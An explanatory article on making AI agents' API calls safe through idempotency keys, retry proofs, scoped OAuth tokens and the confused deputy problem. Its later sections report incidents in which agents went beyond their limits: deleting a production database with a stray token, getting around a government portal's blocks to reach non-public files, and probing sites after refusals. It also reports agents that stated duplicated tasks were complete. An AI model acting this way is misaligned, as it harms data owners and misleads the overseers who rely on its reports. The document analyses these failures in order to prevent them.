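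Stripe advises developers to find out what happened in that case by retrieving the charge, inspecting the request in their dashboard and watching for webhooks, which are messages Stripe sends to the business's server when something changes. It also suggests storing the business's own identifier with each charge. If the agent attaches "invoice 1042", the harness can match a late webhook to the invoice even though it never received a charge reference.

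The 24-hour limit matters for agents that stop and start. If a charge times out on Friday evening and the agent retries it on Monday, Stripe may have deleted the key, in which case it will treat the retry as a new charge. Stripe advises against retrying after 24 hours, with the old key or a new one, and recommends contacting support if the records don't show whether the charge went through. A harness therefore needs to store the time of the first attempt along with the key.

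### The draft standard for the header

Many payment companies accept idempotency keys, but they have no finished standard to follow. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes one at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. An IETF working group is still developing the draft. Its eighth numbered revision, dated 22 October 2026, expires on 25 April 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

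Under the draft, a service should return 400 if a required key is missing, 422 if a client reuses a key with different data, and 409 if the original request is still running. To detect changed data, the service may store a fingerprint of the payload, such as a checksum. It must also publish its rules, including when keys expire. The working group has not settled what a service should return when a client retries a request that has already finished. The current wording calls for a response consistent with the request having been completed as the user intended. A replayed success fits that wording better than a replayed 500.

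An agent that writes its own requests cannot yet rely on the `Idempotency-Key` header, because, as Jena and colleagues warn, a general client cannot assume that an unfamiliar server will respect it. Their unverified list of existing systems includes several that do the same job in other ways. For example, PayPal uses a header called `PayPal-Request-Id`, and Square expects a field in the request body. If a model adds `Idempotency-Key` to a request for a service that ignores it, the request will look protected, but a retry could still repeat the action.

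### Keys when the model retries

Stripe's software libraries can generate a key and retry a failed request automatically. The library reuses the same key for each retry, which prevents a double charge. But if the library stops retrying and the harness returns an error to the model, the model may write a second `create_charge` call. The library can't connect the two calls, so it generates a new key and Stripe makes a new charge.

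Stripe therefore tells developers to create and store their own key if their application may retry across separate library calls or after a restart. It suggests a long random string or a key based on an existing object, such as the ID of a shopping cart. In Dana's case, the obvious object is the invoice.

The key needs more than the invoice number. If Dana pays in two instalments, both payments belong to invoice 1042 and each needs its own key. The harness also needs a new key if her bank declines the card and she supplies another, because the saved result for the old key is the decline. It may create that key only after it knows the first attempt failed and is no longer running. A key such as `invoice-1042-payment-1` stands for one attempt to collect one payment, however many times the harness sends the request.

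### Why checking alone cannot guarantee a single charge

If a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, an agent can only check whether the first request took effect before it retries. In the September 2026 Microsoft preprint *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Jiapeng Li proves that this check cannot always work.

Suppose the charge times out at time t₀ and the service accepts no key. Reads may lag, so a new charge takes a time λ to appear in the list. Compare two possible worlds:

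- In the first, the original request never runs.
- In the second, the service carries it out after a delay δ, at time t₀ + δ.

Now take any policy that decides what to do only from the replies it receives, and suppose that in the first world it always gets the invoice paid within a time T of the timeout. Li's first proposition is that this policy always charges Dana twice in the second world if δ is greater than T + λ. The proof has four steps:

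1. In the first world the original request never charges the card, so the policy can get the invoice paid only by sending the request again. It must do so by t₀ + T.
2. In the second world, the original charge does not appear in the list until t₀ + δ + λ, which is later than t₀ + T. Until the policy resends, every reply is the same as in the first world.
3. The policy acts only on those replies, so it resends in the second world too.
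4. The original request then takes effect as well, and Dana has paid twice.

For example, an agent might check for the charge every minute for ten minutes and then retry. If the service queues the original request and processes it after eleven minutes, all ten checks find nothing and the retry leads to a second charge. A more capable model would not do better, because there is no charge to find when it checks.

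The proof leaves two options. The agent can leave the task unfinished and either report the charge as uncertain or ask a person. Alternatively, the service can guarantee that no request takes effect more than Δ after the timeout. Any charge must then be visible by t₀ + Δ + λ, so the agent can wait until that time and check once. According to Li, few APIs document such a limit.

### Why a reused key can

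The second proposition concerns services that accept keys. It assumes that the service carries out each key at most once and returns the original outcome for repeats. If a failure interrupts a batch, a repeat must continue from where the batch stopped. Under these conditions, an agent that resends the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement causes exactly one execution. The proof has two halves:

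1. *No more than one.* The original, every retry and any copy that the network makes all carry the same key, so only one of them can have an effect.
2. *No fewer than one.* The agent keeps sending until the service acknowledges the action, and the service does that only if the action has happened.

With an idempotency key, the length of the delay no longer matters. If the original request leaves its queue after eleven minutes and the retry has already charged the card, the service finds the key already recorded and does not charge the card again.

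Stripe's version 1 rules satisfy these assumptions only in part. A repeated key prevents a second charge within 24 hours. But after a 500 error, the harness may never receive an acknowledgement, however often it retries with that key, because Stripe returns the saved error each time. A business still needs a way to look up charges after such errors, even if it sends a key with every request.

### The LIMBO experiment

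Li also measured what agents do in these situations, using a sandbox called LIMBO. It simulates six services: billing, email, social media posting, support tickets, a database and software deployment. The agents had realistic jobs, such as billing two or three customers and then notifying the finance team. They could also wait, ask a simulated operator for help, or use their final report to list actions whose outcome was uncertain.

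LIMBO plants a fault in one request per run and keeps a ledger of everything that took effect. Code, not a language model, then compares the ledger with the task. The code counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models. The rates below are for the requests with the fault, and they leave out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the main experiment:

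| What really happened | What the agent received | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action done, reply lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Action done | 500 error | 8% | 47% |
| Action still in progress | Timeout | 56% | 70 to 71% |
| Network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models nearly always checked whether a request had taken effect before retrying it, which is why they did so well when only the reply was missing. Checking first did not work when the request was still in progress, as the first proposition predicts. Each delayed request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, and most agents had checked and retried by then.

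All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still created a duplicate, almost always with a service whose records lag. Suppose an agent submits an email at second 0 and the request times out at second 30. The service sends the email at second 90, and the email can take another 120 seconds to appear in the Sent folder. An agent that knows about the lag waits 120 seconds after the timeout, checks the folder at second 150, finds nothing and sends the email again. It checked too early because it counted the lag from the timeout instead of from when the service sent the email.

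When the network delivered a request twice, the model made no difference, because the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to check. Only an idempotency key in the original request could have prevented the duplicate.

GPT-6 Astra did best with requests still in progress, duplicating 25% of them (margin of error 13 to 42%). In one run that Li describes, it asked the operator instead of posting an announcement again. Agents in general were safer when they had no way to check whether an action had gone through. Frontier models duplicated 13% of these actions, compared with about 30% of those that they could look up but that accepted no key. With no list to consult, they asked the operator in 87% of cases, whereas an empty list made them wrongly confident that the action hadn't gone through.

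### What keys, waiting and automatic retries changed

In the standard version of LIMBO, only billing and one social media platform accept idempotency keys. Frontier models used them without being told to in 98% of the faulty requests where they could. They duplicated only 1.5% of these actions when the fault was a timeout, a 500 error or an interrupted batch. The 56% figure therefore comes mainly from posts, emails, tickets and deployments. Charging a card through a service like Stripe is among the safer actions an agent can take, provided the first request has a key.

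Li then changed the sandbox so that every action that needed a key accepted one. Across four models, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first request or changed it for the retry. Agents resent a request with its original key 432 times while it was still in progress, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused a duplicate.

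Keys also compared well with waiting. Li tested software that holds back a retry for a set time and then checks whether the action has happened. The table shows how often agents completed the task with no duplicates, first when every delayed request took 90 seconds and then when delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours:

| Method | Success, 90-second delay | Success, varied delay | Average time, varied delay |
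|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides by itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys accepted everywhere | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Waiting works very well if a service guarantees a short limit. Here it even beat keys, because agents sometimes forgot to send one. Without that guarantee, waiting an hour was still worse than using a key and took over 50 times as long.

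Automatic retries did the most harm. Many software libraries resend a request after a timeout or a server error, and Li imitated this with up to three retries that the model never saw. The share of tasks that succeeded with no duplicates fell from 72% to 50%. Whenever a reply went missing and the request had no key, the library repeated the action before the model could check whether it had already happened. Retrying only after 429 and 503 replies did no measurable harm, because in LIMBO those replies mean that nothing happened. Developers should check what a library retries by default, and switch off retries after timeouts for any action without a key.

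A safety layer can also make a model less careful. One of Li's add-ons checked for an earlier effect before letting a retry through, and it informed the model that it did so. When a request was still in progress, GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in only 3% of cases, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The add-on's check was no better than the model's own at detecting an unfinished request.

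### What agents reported afterwards

In 90% of the 1,279 main-experiment runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. In 80% of those 1,279 runs, it also listed no action as uncertain. Someone who reads only the agent's message will therefore miss most double charges. The business can find them by comparing the payment service's records with its invoices, for instance by searching daily for two charges on the same invoice.

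The experiment may even understate how often agents duplicate actions, because each task ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates from faults that a check could resolve rose from 12% to 22%. The increase was mostly in weaker models, but frontier models also rose from 4% to 7%. Few owners would think to add such a sentence to a request like "Charge Dana $49 for invoice 1042".

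LIMBO is a poor guide to how often double charges happen in practice. Li deliberately introduced the faults, so the results measure the chance of a duplicate once something has gone wrong, and real networks may rarely deliver a request twice. The services are simulated, the tasks come from only 12 templates, and Li chose the delays. The simulated operator always answers correctly and takes 15 minutes to do so, long after a 90-second delay has ended. A real support desk might check before the delay ends and give the wrong answer. Li added the tests of universal keys and of waiting once the study's plan had been registered, so they count as exploratory. The fall from 28% to 4% is still convincing, because the second proposition explains it and the remaining duplicates have an identifiable cause.

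Three commercial harnesses and a minimal one produced duplicates at similar rates (26 to 30%) when they ran the same models without extra protection.

### How the description of a key changed one model's choices

If the model has to copy the key into its retry, it can copy the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, October 2026) tested this by having the model make a single decision after a timeout. The tasks were to start a software build, open an issue, publish a release or post a review comment. The prompt gave the model the original key and explained that reusing it was safe, that a different key offered no protection, and that a search might miss an action still in progress.

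In some versions the prompt also had one extra line with a second, invalid key. Only the description of that key changed. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, out of 40 decisions each:

| Description of the invalid key | Retried with the right key | Retried with the wrong key | Did not retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
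| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

The words "recovery key" probably suggested that the key was for recovering from a timeout. Three similar phrases had the same effect, with 27 correct retries out of 120, compared with 113 for three neutral phrases. The warning that a key was "not a recommendation" caused no wrong retries, but it made Luna less likely to use the right key, which could leave the action undone if the original request had never run.

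Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The study is weak evidence about how often agents make this mistake, because Liu and colleagues ran all the models with reasoning switched off, on four artificial tasks, and a misleading second key may be rare in real prompts. Still, a log or an example in the prompt could contain a key from another payment. A developer can easily rule the problem out by having the harness attach the key, as it does with the access token, so that the model never has to choose.

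Under a rule that Liu and colleagues also give, a retry is justified only if the original key still protects the action, or if reliable evidence shows that the first attempt ended without any effect and cannot take effect later. An empty search result is not enough evidence. Under this rule, a retry that meets neither condition is a mistake even if it happens to cause no duplicate.

### A wrapper that checks before it retries

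*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a software wrapper around the agent's tools that combines checks and keys. After an unclear reply, the wrapper waits briefly and checks whether the intended result exists. If it does, the wrapper reports success. If it doesn't, the wrapper retries with the same key. If the evidence is unclear, the wrapper checks again.

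The check has to cover the whole intended result. For Dana's payment, it should look for a successful charge of 4900 cents for invoice 1042, since a search by name alone would match any charge on her account. The developer has to write a separate check for each type of action, because software cannot work out the intended result from the API call alone.

The researchers tested the wrapper in August 2026 on two simulated tasks, with 25 runs per setting. In one, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20%, and the share that completed the task rose from 64% to 100%. In the other, which was to record an invoice, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 76% to 20%.

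The comparison exaggerates the wrapper's benefit, because the unprotected agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The study also used only one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried produced duplicates in 20% of runs, against 28% for the full wrapper. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance. But a working key should make retries harmless, so duplicates in a fifth of runs suggest that the key did not cover every repeated action.

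### A key that depends on the time

The way the wrapper forms its key could explain some such failures. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues define it as

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket).

A hash is a function that turns any data into a short code, and the same data always gives the same code. The timestamp bucket is the period in which the request falls. If each bucket lasts five minutes, one might run from 10:00 to 10:05 and the next from 10:05 to 10:10.

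Suppose Dana buys a $49 gift card at 10:01 and another at 10:03, with no invoice for either. Both requests have the same agent, action, payload and time bucket, so they get the same idempotency key. The service treats the second charge as a retry and returns the first reply. The agent reports two successful payments, but Dana has paid only once and the business has lost $49.

The formula can also give the same charge two different keys. For example, the agent might send a charge at 10:04:50 that times out at 10:05:20. If the harness calculates the key again for the retry, the retry falls into the next time bucket and gets a new key. If the first charge also went through, Dana pays twice.

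The published wrapper avoids this second failure within a single call because it uses the same key for the first attempt and the retry. The failure can still happen if the harness crashes and restarts, or if the model writes a new tool call after an error, because the software then has to calculate the key again.

No bucket length solves both problems. If a request can fall anywhere in a bucket of length B, a retry after r seconds gets a new key with probability r/B, as long as r is less than B. A genuine second charge after g seconds gets the old key with probability 1 − g/B, or never if g is at least B. For a retry after 30 seconds and a second purchase after two minutes:

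| Bucket length | Retry gets a new key (possible double charge) | Second purchase gets the old key (missing charge) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 10% | 60% |
| 1 hour | 0.8% | 97% |

A tool that AWS documents for Lambda also hashes the payload, or chosen parts of it, and lets developers set a period in which identical payloads count as duplicates. If that period starts with the first request, a quick retry will fall within it. The tool would still treat two genuine purchases within the period as duplicates, unless the hashed data includes something that tells them apart, such as an order number.

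### What the harness should store before it sends a charge

A more reliable key comes from the reason for the payment, not its timing. Before the harness sends anything, it can write a record like this to permanent storage:

```json
{"purpose": "invoice-1042-payment-1",
 "idempotency_key": "8b1f6c0e-52d7-4a39-9c1e-0d7a4f2e6b35",
 "customer": "cus_207", "amount": 4900, "currency": "usd",
 "first_sent": "2026-10-05T10:04:50Z",
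 "status": "unknown"}
```

The harness needs to save the record containing the key before it sends the charge. If it sent the charge first and crashed before saving the key, it would have no safe way to retry. If it crashes after saving the record, it may be unable to tell whether it sent the request, but it can send it again with the same key and get the right result either way.

When the model requests a charge, the harness looks for a record with the same purpose. If the status is "unknown" and the first attempt was less than 24 hours ago, it resends the stored request with the stored key, even if the model's new request is different. If the status is "succeeded", it returns the existing charge reference. It creates `payment-2` only if the accounts show that Dana still owes money on the invoice. For a purchase without an invoice, the harness can assign an order number when the customer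 places the order, so that separate gift card orders get different keys and a retry reuses the original key.

While the status is "unknown", the agent should tell the owner that the charge may or may not have gone through: "I sent the $49 charge for invoice 1042, but the payment service has not confirmed it. Please don't charge Dana again until I have checked." Otherwise the owner may see an unpaid invoice and charge the card by hand. The payment service will not recognise that charge as a repeat because it has a different key or none.

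## Authorisation: what an agent's credentials permit

A charge that goes through exactly once can still be one that nobody authorised. The service checks the agent's access token on every request, but that check settles only part of the matter, because permission involves four separate questions:

1. Who is calling? The service works this out from the token.
2. What does the token permit? The service compares the request with the permissions it recorded when it issued the token.
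3. What did the user ask for? The answer is in the user's instruction, which the service never receives.
4. What does the service's owner allow? The owner may set this out in its terms or show it by refusing requests, but its software may enforce it badly.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent has a valid token for the payment service. The business owner has told it to charge Dana for invoice 1042 and to find out what card fees other shops pay.

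| Request | Caller known | Token accepted | User asked for it | Service's owner allows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge Dana $49 for invoice 1042 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Charge Dana $49 for invoice 1043 as well | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open a file of other shops' fees that the payment company forgot to protect | Yes | Yes | In a sense | No |

The service would return a 2xx code for all three requests, so a success code is poor evidence that anyone wanted the action, even though it is good evidence that the token worked.

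### From API keys to OAuth

The simplest credential is an API key, which is a long random string. The owner creates a key on the service's website and copies it into the harness's configuration. The harness puts the key in the `Authorization` header of each request. The service looks up the account and permissions that belong to the key, then either carries out the request or returns a 401 or 403 error. The key usually works until someone deletes it, and it works for anyone who has a copy.

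Copying keys by hand also causes mistakes. To connect an outside app, customers of Railway, which hosts companies' software and databases, used to have to find the right settings page, create a token with the right permissions and paste it into the app's site (Railway, 2026). If the token stopped working, they had to start again.

OAuth, the usual system for letting one program act on a person's account at another, avoids this:

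1. The agent's developer registers the agent with the service.
2. The harness opens the service's login page in the owner's browser and includes a list of scopes, which are the permissions it wants, such as `invoices:read`.
3. The owner logs in, reads the list and approves it.
4. The service sends the browser back to the agent's address with a one-time code.
5. The harness exchanges the code for an access token and often a refresh token.
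6. The harness sends the access token with each request until it expires, then uses the refresh token to get a new one.

The agent never handles the owner's password, and the scope is only an upper limit on its access. At Railway, for example, an app that requests administrator access for an ordinary member gets only member access, and the user chooses which projects to share with it.

Expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful. If tokens last an hour and a thief copies one at a random moment, it has 30 minutes left on average. Shopify, an online shop platform, gives this reason in *Expiring offline access tokens required for new public apps starting April 1st* for a rule it introduced in 2026. The rule exempts existing apps. A thief who also copies the refresh token can get new access tokens, so the harness should store the two separately. Expiry does little to limit the damage from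 an agent's own mistakes, because an agent can make hundreds of wrong charges in an hour.

### A permission that names the amount and the payee

Suppose the agent has to pay Northside Printing's $120 invoice. With a scope called `payments`, its token might let it send any sum to any account. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, an internet standard also known as RFC 9396, explain that scopes work for general permissions such as reading a profile but cannot express permission to pay a particular sum to a particular merchant. The standard adds a field called `authorization_details`, which can. Its main example is a transfer of €123.50 to "Merchant A" at a stated bank account. The printer's bill would look like this:

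```json
[{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate", "status"],
  "locations": ["https://api.payments.example/v1/transfers"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "120.00"},
  "creditorName": "Northside Printing",
  "creditorAccount": {"number": "4417"}
}]
```

The harness sends these details when it asks for permission. The authorisation server, the part of the service that issues tokens, shows them to the owner. If the owner approves, the server issues a token tied to the details and makes them available to the payment API, which can then check each payment against them. If the agent tries to send $1,200, or to pay another account because of a prompt injection in the invoice, the API refuses. The account number has to come from the business's own records, though, because if the owner approves a wrong number, the API will enforce that too.

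The authorisation server must reject a request that has an unknown type or field, or lacks a required field. It must also report what it granted, which may differ from what the agent requested. For example, an agent might ask to read account information and let the user choose which accounts. The harness can later request a token with fewer permissions than the user approved, so a step that only lists accounts doesn't need a token that permits payments.

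A developer can still grant too much by accident, because an object that lists several actions and several kinds of data grants every combination of them. An object with the actions `read` and `write` and the data types `invoices` and `refunds` grants four rights, including the right to create refunds. A developer who wants the agent to write invoices but only read refunds needs a separate object for each data type.

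The standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues defines no general method for deciding whether one permission is narrower than another, because each API defines what its own fields mean. Each service has to work that out for itself. A limit on the amount of a payment doesn't limit how many payments the agent can make. If the token lasts an hour and the service lets the agent reuse it, the agent could pay the printer $120 five times. The permission details also pass through the user's browser, so a client that needs to be sure nobody has altered them has to sign them or send them by another route.

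A draft extension, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), lets a service respond to a token with insufficient permissions by returning an error that includes the missing permission, in a form the client can use in its next request for approval. An agent that can't pay the printer could then ask the owner for that one permission.

### The confused deputy

Even a carefully limited token can do harm if the program that holds it acts on instructions from several people. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a company that rented out computer time. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. The company had also given the compiler permission to write statistics to a system folder, which held the billing records too. One customer entered the billing file's name for the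 debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote the company's bills.

The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to state which one it was using. He rejects several fixes. The compiler could refuse certain file names, but someone would have to update the list whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The company added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

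His solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and grants access to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the notes file, and the company would give it one for the statistics file. A customer without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

A bookkeeping agent that answers customers' emails has the same problem as the compiler. Suppose a stranger writes, "Please refund charge ch_777 to my new card." The stranger cannot issue refunds, but the agent can, because it holds the business's token. In a capability design, the harness would first identify the customer who sent the email, then give the agent a token for that customer's records only. A request to refund someone else's charge would then fail, even if the email misled the agent. The design depends on identifying the sender correctly, and a name in an email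 is weak proof of identity.

MCP servers can have the same problem because they stand between an agent and another service. Model Context Protocol lists the confused deputy among the risks that developers should address. When the charge to Dana goes through an MCP server, the harness should send a token that the authorisation server issued for `mcp.payments.example`. The MCP server should check that token, then use a different token of its own for `api.payments.example`.

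The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires a client to name the intended server when it requests a token, and requires the server to check that each token it receives was meant for it. The protocol also forbids token passthrough, in which the server forwards the client's token to the next service. For passthrough to a payment API to work, the API would have to accept tokens meant for the MCP server. Anyone who obtained such a token could then call the API directly and bypass the MCP server's checks.

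*Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Railway where this check was missing. In October 2026, an attacker stole a credential meant only for software builds, and another internal system accepted it.

Separate tokens solve only part of the problem. If the MCP server uses one powerful token on behalf of many businesses, it still has to check that Dana is a customer of the business that made the request. Otherwise one business could charge another's customers.

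### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates the loss of its live database to 24 April 2026, which was a Friday. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted its data. Two detailed accounts exist, one by the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and one from Railway by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Put together, they give this sequence:

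1. The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, and found that a credential there did not match.
2. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. It found a Railway token on the user's machine, in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent one POST request to Railway's GraphQL endpoint, with the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier.
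5. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live data.

Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them.

The service knew which account the token belonged to, the token permitted the deletion, and Railway let customers delete their own volumes. Only the user's consent was missing, and nothing in the request could have shown Railway that. The two companies disagree about much of the rest:

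| | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token | PocketOS made it to manage web domains and had no warning that it could delete volumes. Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. | It had access to the whole account. Narrower tokens existed, but the page for creating them did not make the choice clear. |
| Confirmation | The API asked for none. | The API ran deletions at once, as automated scripts had always relied on. The dashboard delayed them by 48 hours. |
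| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went too. The newest usable copy was three months old. | Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere. The deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable. |
| Recovery | Railway could not say after 30 hours whether it was possible. | Railway recovered the database. |

Each side is partly right about the token. Railway's *Public API*, its guide for developers, lists tokens for an account, for one workspace and for one environment within a project, so a customer can limit where a token works. It lists none that can only read or only manage domains. If the domains that PocketOS managed belonged to its live service, a token for the live environment would have been the sensible choice, and that token might still have been able to delete the live volume, even if the page for creating tokens had been clearer.

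In *API Token Read Only Access*, a customer called mariocodesforfun asked on Railway's forum whether a read-only token existed. One reply pointed out that a token inherits its user's access, so a customer could invite a separate user with a limited role. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, another customer, dimau, wanted a read-only token to protect live data from an agent. The accepted answer was that Railway had none, and it recommended written instructions telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. However, PocketOS already had written rules against destructive commands.

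The argument about backups is partly about timing. Crane wrote while the data was still missing and his customers were working from the three-month-old copy. In a post from 27 April, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, he confirmed that Railway had recovered the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the recovery at two days, and SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* puts it at about an hour. Both may be right if the restoration took an hour once Railway's engineers began it. Either way, PocketOS had no backup it could restore by itself and depended on Railway to have one.

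Crane also asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, although headlines called it a confession. A model writes such an answer afterwards, based on the conversation so far, and a user's question about a disaster tends to prompt an apology. Live Science adds that earlier studies found agents trying to please their users. The request, the token's permissions and the written rules are better evidence because other people can inspect them.

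Railway made or promised these changes:

- Every deletion through the API now waits 48 hours, and the customer can undo it in that time.
- The deletion of a volume's backups is delayed as well.
- Railway will look again at how customers create tokens, so that the access each one gives is obvious.

The delay is the most valuable of these because it works regardless of which token the agent uses or why it deletes the data. It doesn't prevent the outage that follows a deletion, and it helps only if someone notices in time. If a company closes for the weekend, a deletion on Friday afternoon becomes final on Sunday afternoon, before staff return.

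Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools, short-lived tokens and no token stored on disk. This setup would have blocked the route the agent took here, if no older token was left on the machine. But an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so his claim that an agent connected this way can't "go rogue" goes too far.

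### The Medicare portal

PocketOS lost its own data through its own token. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to a government that had never given it access.

During an internal evaluation, OpenAI gave a model the task of researching public spending on medicines. The agent went to a website with statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare*, the site repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, and the agent tried other methods until it reached areas closed to the public. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The agent also wrote files to an internal server.

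The known harm is limited. The site held totals, not individual records, and ran separately from the claims and payments systems. According to a statement in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records and acknowledged that its models "took actions we did not intend".

Much of the controversy was about the delay in reporting. According to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*, the agent got in on 18 June and OpenAI discovered it on 11 August. The company informed the agency that runs the site on 10 September, by an email to a public mailbox, 84 days after the access and 30 days after the discovery. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation unacceptable and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's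 Medicare breach* (2026) later reported emails and texts that show delays in Canberra. The government has since taken the site offline and is considering referring the case to the police.

The research task was ordinary, and the agent looked for what OpenAI had asked for. But it lacked the site owner's permission, as the repeated refusals plainly showed. When another method worked, it showed only that the server's software had not stopped the request, not that the owner had permitted it.

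Other cases are less clear. Diario TI reports that the research group Transluce investigated three more episodes, in which agents tested websites for weaknesses after ordinary requests had failed. Transluce found no evidence that the agents broke in. When the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's main site blocked a download, an agent fetched the same file from a server the institute used to prepare its website. The file was public, but the institute had not offered that server to visitors.

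The agent should have reported the block and let a person decide whether to download the file by hand or ask the institute for it. Even though anyone may read a public file, the agent could not know why the site had blocked it. The site might have been limiting automated traffic, or it might have withdrawn the file because of an error.

### What each remedy would have stopped

The table compares remedies for these two cases and the earlier example of a $49 charge to the wrong Dana. The entries are judgements based on the published accounts.

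| Remedy | PocketOS deletion | Medicare files | Charge to the wrong Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that expire within an hour | Probably stopped | No effect | No effect |
| A token limited to managing domains | Stopped | No effect | No effect |
| A token that names the customer and amount | Does not apply | No effect | Stopped, if the owner spots the wrong name |
| No tokens in files the agent can read | Stopped | No effect | No effect |
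| A rule in the harness | Stopped only if the agent cannot avoid the harness | Stopped, if the rule ends the attempt after a refusal | Stopped by a check against the invoice |
| A rule at the service | Made reversible by a delay | Stopped, if the site enforces its limits | Stopped only if the service has the invoice |

Better tokens would probably not have helped in the Medicare case, since the published accounts mention no token. The harness could instead have required a person's approval before the agent tried another way into a site that had refused a request. But many websites block automated programs by default, so an agent doing research under this rule would stop often.

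As PocketOS shows, an agent that can run commands can search the disk for other credentials, including ones that people have forgotten, so keeping the token out of the model's context isn't enough. The business should run the agent in a closed environment that contains only the files for its task, and delete old tokens.

A proxy outside that environment can then add the token to each request and apply rules such as these:

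```
allow create_charge when
    the invoice is unpaid
    and the customer matches the invoice
    and the amount is no more than the balance due
    and today's charges, including this one, total $2,000 or less
allow requests that only read invoices and customers
refuse everything else
```

The $2,000 limit holds even if every other check fails, so the owner knows the most the agent can charge in a day. The proxy applies its rules regardless of what the model outputs.

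Crane's main argument is that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that services have to enforce the rules themselves. Fortune (2025) reports a supporting case, in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. Incidents like this show that agents sometimes break written rules, but not how often, because news outlets rarely report on agents that follow them.

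The earlier tests of Cordon, and of choosing tools in advance in AgentDojo, support enforcing rules outside the model, but neither measured the effect of narrow tokens. The case for narrow tokens rests mostly on how they work. If a service refuses every deletion request made with a particular token, it will also refuse those an agent makes with it.

### When narrow permissions get in the way

The main objection to narrow permissions is that they break useful work. DigitalOcean, another hosting company, faced this problem when it tightened its scopes. Its API had let a token create one kind of resource through the endpoint for another, even if the token lacked the scope for the first. For example, a token without the scope for tags could create a tag while creating a server. The company announced a breaking change, planned for April 2025, that would require every relevant scope. Customers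 had to search their own software for such requests, review the scopes on their tokens and create new tokens where a scope was missing.

Agents make the problem harder because nobody knows in advance which requests a task will need. An agent that prepares the monthly accounts may find halfway through that it needs to read a bank statement. If it stops with a 403 error every few minutes, the owner will be tempted to give it a token for the whole account. PocketOS ended up with such a token without meaning to.

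A missing permission can also lead an agent to look for a way around it. The PocketOS agent began its search after a credential failed, and the OpenAI agent changed its methods after a website blocked it. Narrower tokens will cause more refusals, so they could make this behaviour more common. A business that adopts them should therefore remove stray credentials and give the agent an easy way to request the permissions it lacks, such as the error format in the draft OAuth extension.

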